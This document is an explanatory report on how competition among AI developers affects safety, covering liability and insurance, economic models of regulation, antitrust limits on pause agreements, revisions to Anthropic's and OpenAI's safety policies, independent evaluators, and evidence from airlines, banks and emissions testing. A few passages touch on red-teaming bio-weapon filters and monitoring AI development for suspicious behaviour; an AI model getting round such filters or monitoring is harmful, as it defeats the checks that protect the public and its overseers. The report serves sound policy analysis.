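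Insurers have been cautious. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Some businesses' ordinary insurance may therefore not cover a chatbot's mistakes. Some insurers do cover AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, audits them against its own safety standard, and a company has to pass the audit to get cover.

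The developers of the underlying models are harder to insure. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Insurers can absorb a large loss if it is independent of their other losses. But thousands of businesses may use the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

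Insurance fails for the same reason as liability if a disaster's damages exceed the insurers' capital, because the insurers could not pay the full damages either. Weil adds that a regulator that required insurance would have to estimate the most harm each system was likely to do. Insurers would need similar estimates to set their prices, and both would depend on the unreliable tests that developers use now.

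### When developers think their models are safe

Three economists, João Guerreiro, Sérgio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, have modelled the choice between liability, taxes and regulation, and changed their recommendation when they changed the model. In both versions, a developer can test an AI system on a limited group of users before deciding whether to release it fully. Any harm falls on everyone, but the developer considers only the harm it suffers itself. Suppose each additional user gains $100 and the population is a million. Adding a user then benefits society only if the resulting harm to each person is below about a hundredth of a cent, but the developer would accept harm to itself of up to $100.

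*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that chooses how novel to make its system. More novel systems are more useful, but their harms are more uncertain. If the regulator only decides which finished systems can be sold, the developer still builds too risky a system, because it considers all of its profit but hardly any of the harm that remains after approval. Mandatory testing alone also fails, because a developer that pays nothing for the harm has little reason to withdraw a system after a bad result.

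Full liability would solve the problem in this version. Liability capped at the developer's revenue works only after testing has revealed the harm. Suppose a system earns $100 million, which is also its total benefit to society, and has an even chance of doing either $300 million of harm or none. Releasing it untested would cost society $50 million on average, but the developer would gain $50 million on average, because it would pay only $100 million if the harm occurred. Once a test has shown that the system is harmful, the developer would have to give up all its revenue, so it has nothing to gain from a release. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore combine compulsory testing with liability, without requiring developers to get official approval. When testing is cheap, the result is close to the best possible one.

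The revised version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), drops the assumption that developers and the public agree about the danger. Suppose a release is worth $60 million, and society sees a 10 percent chance that it will do $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so society would rather do without it. The developer puts the chance at only 2 percent. It expects a Pigouvian tax on any harm that occurs to cost it $20 million, so it releases the system and expects to gain $40 million. Although the tax rate is correct, it doesn't prevent the release, because the developer thinks harm is less likely than society does.

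The government could instead impose a $100 million tax in advance, based on its own estimate. That would stop the release, but it would not lead to the right amount of testing. An optimistic developer values a trial more because it expects the trial to show that its system is safe, so it exposes too many people to an untested product. To correct this, the government would have to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, which it cannot observe, and developers would sound worried if that lowered their tax.

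Guerreiro and colleagues now propose that a regulator make two decisions. It first allows a full release or limits the developer to a trial with a set number of users. After the trial, it approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it. This approach works even if developers are too optimistic or couldn't pay for the harm, because it doesn't depend on what they expect to pay.

The two versions differ partly because the earlier one assumes that a test reveals the harm exactly. In the later one, the test leaves some doubt, and a developer with limited liability can ignore the worst possibilities. But the later model also leaves out the developer's choice of how novel a system to build, which is why approval alone fails in the 2023 version. Its case for approval is therefore strongest for systems that already exist. A regulator that also wants developers to build less dangerous systems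 may still need liability.

Both models assume that withdrawing a system ends the harm, but this is not true of published model weights. The assumption that developers are the optimists is also questionable, because the heads of several leading AI companies have said publicly that the technology could cause human extinction. They may still think their own companies' models are safer than everyone else's.

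### Private regulators with a government licence

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest that governments license private companies to regulate AI. A government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators would have to meet them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its requirements. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that missed its targets.

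The proposal is meant to help with Shavell's knowledge problem, because private regulators could pay for scarce technical staff and change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. Unlike liability, private regulation also acts before an accident. Its weakness is that developers choose their regulator and may prefer a lenient one. Rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks whose securities they rated were paying them.

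*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how the government should pay such regulators. In its model, paying them a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch can backfire, because developers learn how thorough their regulator is and behave accordingly. Suppose thorough inspection costs a regulator $2 million and the bounty is $10 million. The thorough regulator's clients all behave well, so it collects no bounties and loses $2 million, leaving it worse off than a regulator that barely inspects.

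Bova and colleagues propose paying every regulator unless the government finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. If the payment is $10 million, a thorough regulator earns $8 million after the cost of its inspections. A careless regulator's clients cut corners, and if the government discovers this half the time, that regulator earns $5 million on average. Thorough inspection is more profitable as long as the government would discover more than a fifth of such failures.

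That condition may hold for chatbots that give bad medical advice, because the failures are frequent and leave evidence. It is much harder to meet for catastrophes, because a private regulator could overlook a serious danger for years without an accident exposing it. The government would need its own experts to notice, and would then be doing much of the work it had hoped to delegate.

### Agreements between developers

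Developers could also try to end the race themselves through a binding agreement, which could have the same effect as Gan's common rule without a regulator. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Such a pact might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements among competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could fall into this category. Even if a court weighed the benefits, safety might not count as one. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected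 the defence.

Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers stop work on a type of model once a test shows that it has dangerous abilities. The legal risk is small if each developer decides for itself whether to stop, greater if they all sign contracts with the same auditor, and greatest if they sign an agreement with one another. Unfortunately, the firm commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove in court that an agreement existed.

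Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may also deter developers from less drastic cooperation, such as testing models jointly or sharing safety information, even when this would clearly be beneficial. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect such work, perhaps by copying the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

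The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day, according to the lawsuit that followed. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists obstacles to a slowdown, including foreign competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition. Amodei also wrote that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some of their conversations. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, though no exemption had become law when the dispute broke out.

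OpenAI did not wait for a waiver. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said so two days after the essay, and that its policy chief then confirmed several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies in a complaint that relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies understood the legal risk, so a company that asks for permission may be creating evidence against itself.

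In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue that a joint slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable, and that competition holds each company responsible for its own conduct. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The models of racing suggest that competition does the opposite, at least for catastrophes, but the plaintiffs have a point about customers, whose losses Gan's common rule leaves out. An agreement could remove the pressure to race, but the companies would still have no financial reason to consider harm to outsiders. They might not even agree to be careful. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, firms that could coordinate would release untested models sooner.

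Officials were hostile to the request. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while also lobbying for regulation. Ferguson's personal opinion was that the regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let the established companies cooperate. His argument resembles Stigler's. In October, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse", and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies were seeking a broad exemption, although Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

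Many antitrust specialists doubt that an exemption is necessary. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a group of unnamed experts, and hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common view was that the agencies should offer guidance, for example by telling companies in advance whether they would challenge a plan. One expert warned that companies in other industries had often used safety as an excuse for joint standards that suppressed competition.

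Guidance would help more with joint testing than with a pause. A promise from federal agencies does not bind state attorneys general, and it doesn't prevent private suits like the subscribers', in which companies can owe three times the damage. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified levels of danger, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts likewise rejected an exemption and called for regulation in advance. A private agreement to pause, meant to replace a common rule, might need such a rule to be lawful.

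## Whether competition has reduced safety work at AI companies

The racing models predict that a company with close rivals will take less care than it would without them. Nobody can observe how careful the same company would have been with weaker rivals, so all the evidence is indirect. A company that halves its testing time may be trying to beat a competitor, or it may have automated the tests. A company's own explanation for a change helps, and Anthropic has given the fullest one.

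### How Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched each with a set of safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's abilities were well short of the next level or the stronger safeguards were already in place.

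Anthropic's commitment always had an exception. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was.

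On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes between the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals and those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". These measures include security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model's weights, which Anthropic had previously listed among its own future requirements.

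In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more information. It publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report explaining why the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If it defends a decision partly by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe the competition and get the report approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions.

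An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
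| Strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That situation is the main concern in the racing models, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in it.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument in the policy is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also argues that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

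Anthropic's announcement (2026) also gives reasons that have less to do with rivals. The company found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

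Anthropic also blamed politics, saying it had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It added that some of the safeguards it might eventually need could be impossible for one company to build, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

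Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger huge costs or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, has defended the new version at length.

The ambiguity of the tests and the limits of security would be problems even for a company with no rivals. Competition makes them worse because a company that waits for a better test risks falling behind. By Anthropic's own account, competition helped to weaken a promise about future safety. It did not weaken safeguards already in use, which Williams and Freund confirm that Anthropic kept. Anthropic changed the policy because it feared that careless companies would overtake a careful one that paused, though it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen".

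A company's explanation of its own conduct is imperfect evidence, because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting to wanting more revenue. In the racing models, though, these would be much the same motive. Kaplan told *TIME* that the change was not a U-turn.

### What the critics said

Williams and Freund were dismayed at first. A pause would have been a costly, and therefore believable, sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. A risk report in which the company admits the danger is too high but defends the release anyway will attract much less attention. They also feared that companies that had modelled their policies on Anthropic's would drop their commitments without publishing anything in exchange.

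They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. If the problem is that no company can act alone, then by its own logic Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it does.

They eventually came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. If Anthropic had kept the promise and used the exception, it would have had a reason to understate how much its models added to the danger. They prefer honesty about the constraints to a promise that nobody would keep. However, if they are right that a prominent voluntary commitment was never likely to bind, then removing it changed what the company said more than what it did, and similar commitments elsewhere are weak evidence of how careful companies are.

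### The policy since February

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since but has not restored the commitment to pause. On 2 December, its policy page listed version 3.4, of July 2026, as the latest. In April, after readers complained that the wording was unclear, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider" pausing even outside the three situations in the appendix, which are otherwise unchanged, but does not commit it to do so.

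Some of the revisions strengthen oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Others are harder to judge. Anthropic used to promise to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. It also rewrote the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which now requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without such help, so AI that merely prevents a slowdown doesn't meet it.

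*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic amended its share prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it reached a comparable threshold without the matching safeguards, unless it used the exception. The new policy instead calls for ambitious security research, systematic tests of how the models behave, and logging of all critical development work so that AI can search the records for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic has to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors are demonstrably safer. So the February change may already have made a difference, although nobody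 can know whether Anthropic would have declared the threshold met if that had threatened to stop its work.

Outsiders have also found the threshold hard to apply. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed it. This supports the company's complaint that thresholds are ambiguous. A pause that depends on the difference between 1.97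 and 2 would be hard to defend to shareholders or to staff who wanted to carry on.

Anthropic has not slowed down in the face of competition. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slower pace. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. Companies have to warn investors about threats to the business in a prospectus, so Anthropic may have exaggerated them. But the incentive the prospectus describes is quite close to the one in Gan's model, in which each developer hurries because it would lose the prize by waiting.

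### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, also takes competitors' actions into account. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

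The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but the minimum it sets falls when a rival's safety gets worse. Suppose safety could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI requires 80 when a rival releases a dangerous model with 40. OpenAI could then drop to 45. If the rival responded by dropping to 30, OpenAI could drop to 35 and still be the safer of the two. The condition about overall risk ought to stop this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met, and it can more easily argue that one more careless model adds little risk as the others get worse.

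The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected pressure from rivals and wanted room to respond. It isn't evidence that the company has lowered any safeguard, since a careful firm might write the same clause as a precaution. OpenAI published it six months after Anthropic had broadened its own exception in a similar way, so OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example.

### Shorter tests and late reports

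The strongest reports of hurried testing concern OpenAI. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous capabilities, down from several months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to competitive pressure.

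OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. A few days later METR published its own evaluation of o3, one of the new models, and noted that it had done the work in a relatively short time. This confirms that the testing was hurried but doesn't explain why. Automated tests can be faster without being worse, but they are less likely to catch a danger that nobody has thought to test for. The GPT-4 tester described a danger that took months to find.

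Other complaints concern safety reports that were late or never published. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the usual safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. It said the release had been experimental and that it had tested the model internally. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise it had made to governments the year before. The company denied breaking it.

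xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. A report followed in August. In February 2026 former employees told *The Verge* that safety work at xAI was practically dead. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job there, not one department's.

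A company that publishes a safety report late may still have finished its tests before releasing the model. In that case, the delay deprives outsiders of information but doesn't make the model more dangerous. Competition is also only one possible reason for neglecting safety. One of the former xAI employees said that Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship, and a company run on that belief might neglect safety even if it had no rivals. The staff who spoke to the *Financial Times* blamed competition, but they spoke anonymously and could see only part of the company's reasoning.

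### An experiment with volunteers

An experiment could in principle settle whether competition reduces safety work, because the researcher decides who competes with whom. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

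The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, or each player won 50 if they tied. Players also earned 1 unit each in every round when both played safe, and 2 each when both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. A winner who had played unsafe risked losing everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

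The rules imply the following expected earnings in a nine-round race for players who never change their choice:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, a player earns more by playing unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 percent, both players do well if both stay safe, but a player who stays safe against a rival determined to play unsafe earns almost nothing.

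Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Players facing a 90 percent maximum risk chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 percent. Players' general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

The clearest of the other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people was that players copied their rivals. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.9. That would raise an even chance of playing unsafe to about 65 percent.

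The result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is barely statistically significant by the usual standard, and is not significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. Patterns found after the original hypotheses fail are also more likely to be due to chance, so someone should repeat the experiment with these patterns as the hypotheses.

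More basically, the experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival and the researchers never varied the strength of the competition. To show that, it would have needed some participants to develop the technology alone or for a smaller prize. Unsafe choices also endangered only the people who made them, so the experiment leaves out the risk to third parties at the centre of the argument about AI.

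A game like this can show whether ordinary people behave as economists have assumed, and the copying suggests that they do hurry when a rival hurries. It can't show how strong this effect is in a company, where engineers, lawyers and a board all help decide whether to release a model, a mistake can bring lawsuits, and the prize is worth billions. Those differences could make companies more or less careful than the volunteers.

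### Competition to be safer

Competition can also push companies towards more safety, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how this works in recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect, but accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

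Businesses that use AI have reasons to pay for reliability, as in Tsoy's model of the travel agencies. A bank will not buy a chatbot that leaks its clients' details. But customers pay for safety they can notice. Filters that block questions about biological weapons give an honest customer nothing, and they cost money to run. In tests Anthropic published in early 2025, its filters increased the computing needed to run a model by almost a quarter. The company has used filters of this kind since May 2025 and says they were feasible at reasonable cost. So, while competing with several close rivals, it kept paying for at least one safeguard that its customers had little reason to value.

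Published safety frameworks are another sign. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. Imitation and governments probably both played a part. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, a few days before a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies promised governments that they would have one.

Anthropic has also met some of its voluntary goals. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic set this goal itself and judged whether it had met it.

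In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had given six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

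No law forced either company to do this, and both gave up some secrecy, which is valuable in a race. Anthropic made its commitment first and OpenAI followed within about two months, which fits Amodei's account. But in late September the White House had persuaded leading companies to sign a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, advocated similar steps. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, to the White House or to the prospect of legislation.

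The first results also show what assessors can't do. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That purpose is reasonable and might even slow the race, but it means that competition limits what the public can learn from assessors, and readers must take their conclusions largely on trust. METR did at least have the right to reveal that evidence had been redacted. Neither arrangement gives an assessor the power to stop a release.

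### The missing figures

None of this evidence measures how much companies spend on safety or how that spending changes as competition grows. No leading developer regularly publishes figures that outsiders could compare with another company's.

An increase in a company's safety spending would not show whether competition had reduced its safety work. Suppose a developer spent $50 million on safety out of a budget of $1 billion, and three years later spends $200 million out of $10 billion. Its safety spending has quadrupled, but safety's share of the budget has fallen from 5 to 2 percent, and its models may have become ten times as dangerous. Neither the total nor the share shows what the company would have spent if its rivals had been weaker.

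In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team doing this work had never received anything close to that, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. This episode is the closest thing to direct evidence that commercial work displaced safety work at a leading company. But a company without rivals might also prefer products to research that earns nothing, so a simple externality explains the episode at least as well as a race does.

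Better figures would need a common definition of safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the whole cost as safety or none of it. It would be easier to compare the computing power each company gives to research on catastrophic risks, the number of people who do that work, and the number of days testers have with the final version of a model before release. If companies published these figures for every major model, researchers could check whether testing gets shorter when a rival is about to launch. The embedded assessors may already have access to some of these figures, but they would need the companies' permission to publish anything confidential.

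## What other industries show about competition and safety rules

AI companies publish too little for anyone to measure how competition affects their safety work. Much better data is available on airlines, banks, power plants and factories. Researchers have used it to study whether competition or a shortage of money makes firms less careful, and whether safety rules prevent enough harm to justify their cost.

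### Airline profits and accidents

An airline that is short of money can postpone maintenance or hire less experienced pilots, and its passengers may not notice. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for signs of this in the records of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's operating margin, roughly its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue, with its accidents in the following year. Because the margin came from the year before the accidents, the cost of those accidents could not explain a low margin.

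In Rose's study of airlines, an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in better and worse years. This makes it less likely that the result arose because some airlines have managers who are good at both making money and avoiding crashes.

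Among small airlines, the estimated effect of profit on accidents was two to three times the average, but there was no clear effect among large airlines. Rose suggests this may be because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, watches large airlines more closely, or because they can borrow more easily in a bad year.

Low profits are not the same as competition, though. In 1978 Congress let US airlines compete freely on fares and routes, and Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. The FAA's safety rules stayed in force, so this finding is about increased competition under an active safety regulator.

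According to BYU, its researcher Peter Madsen later studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. Each 10 percent deviation from the target, in either direction, went with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. Managers who can just reach a target may be tempted to spend less on safety, while those far from it have less to gain. Rose would have expected the airlines that fell far short to be the most dangerous. Madsen measured profit against each airline's own recent past, so his result doesn't directly contradict Rose's, but the two together make it hard to say that poorer airlines are always less safe.

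### Banks with less to lose

When the government insures a bank's deposits, the bank can take risks without frightening its depositors, because they will get their money back if it fails. But the owners would lose the bank's charter, its licence to operate, which gives them a reason to limit those risks. A charter is worth more when the bank has few competitors.

Suppose the owners have $5 million in the bank and the charter is worth another $20 million. A risky set of loans has an even chance of earning them $15 million or destroying the bank, which would cost them the full $25 million. The expected gain is $7.5 million and the expected loss is $12.5 million, so they refuse. If new competitors reduce the charter's value to $5 million, the expected loss falls to $5 million and the gamble becomes attractive, even though the owners are no more reckless than before.

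*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) uses this mechanism to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for most of 50 years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. The working paper describes a sample of 85 large banking firms from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that banks with more valuable charters held more capital and paid less to borrow from uninsured lenders, which suggests the lenders considered them safer. The weakness is that Keeley inferred a bank's market power from its share price, which also reflects interest rates, bad loans and much else.

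Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, found a cleaner test of competition in nineteenth-century American banking. Founding a national bank took twice as much capital in a town of more than 6,000 people as in a smaller one, so new banks could more easily enter towns just below the limit. Banks in those towns lent more, which helped the local economy, but they also took more risks and failed more often.

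In theory, competition can also make banks safer. *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and De Nicoló, 2005) points out that competing banks charge lower interest, which gives their borrowers less reason to take risks. The historical evidence favours Keeley's view that competition makes banks riskier, but it comes from small-town banks that had no deposit insurance.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

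Many American states license private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers want to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage does the test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so a garage cannot attract drivers by charging less.

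Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by a little under a tenth of a percentage point. Since only about 7 percent of cars fail, one more rival leads a station to pass roughly one in every 100 cars it would otherwise fail. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate continued to rise until a station had five or six rivals.

The details point to cheating rather than better repairs:

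- **Older cars:** competition raised pass rates for cars built before 2001, whose test results mechanics can manipulate more easily, but had almost no effect on newer ones.
- **New stations:** each nearby rival affected a station in its first year about four times as much as an established one.
- **Luxury cars:** their owners seldom switch stations, and competition had no clear effect on their results.

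Bennett and colleagues also looked at stations that test only the vehicles of one organisation, such as a city or a university, and so have no customers to lose. Their pass rates fell by about 0.8 points for each nearby station, which competition can't explain. Areas with many stations may differ in ways the study does not capture. If cars there are in worse condition, the true effect of competition on ordinary stations could be larger than estimated.

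Carmakers seem to respond the same way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared cars' actual emissions with the legal standards and counted how many similar models a buyer could choose instead. The study found more cheating where competition was fiercer.

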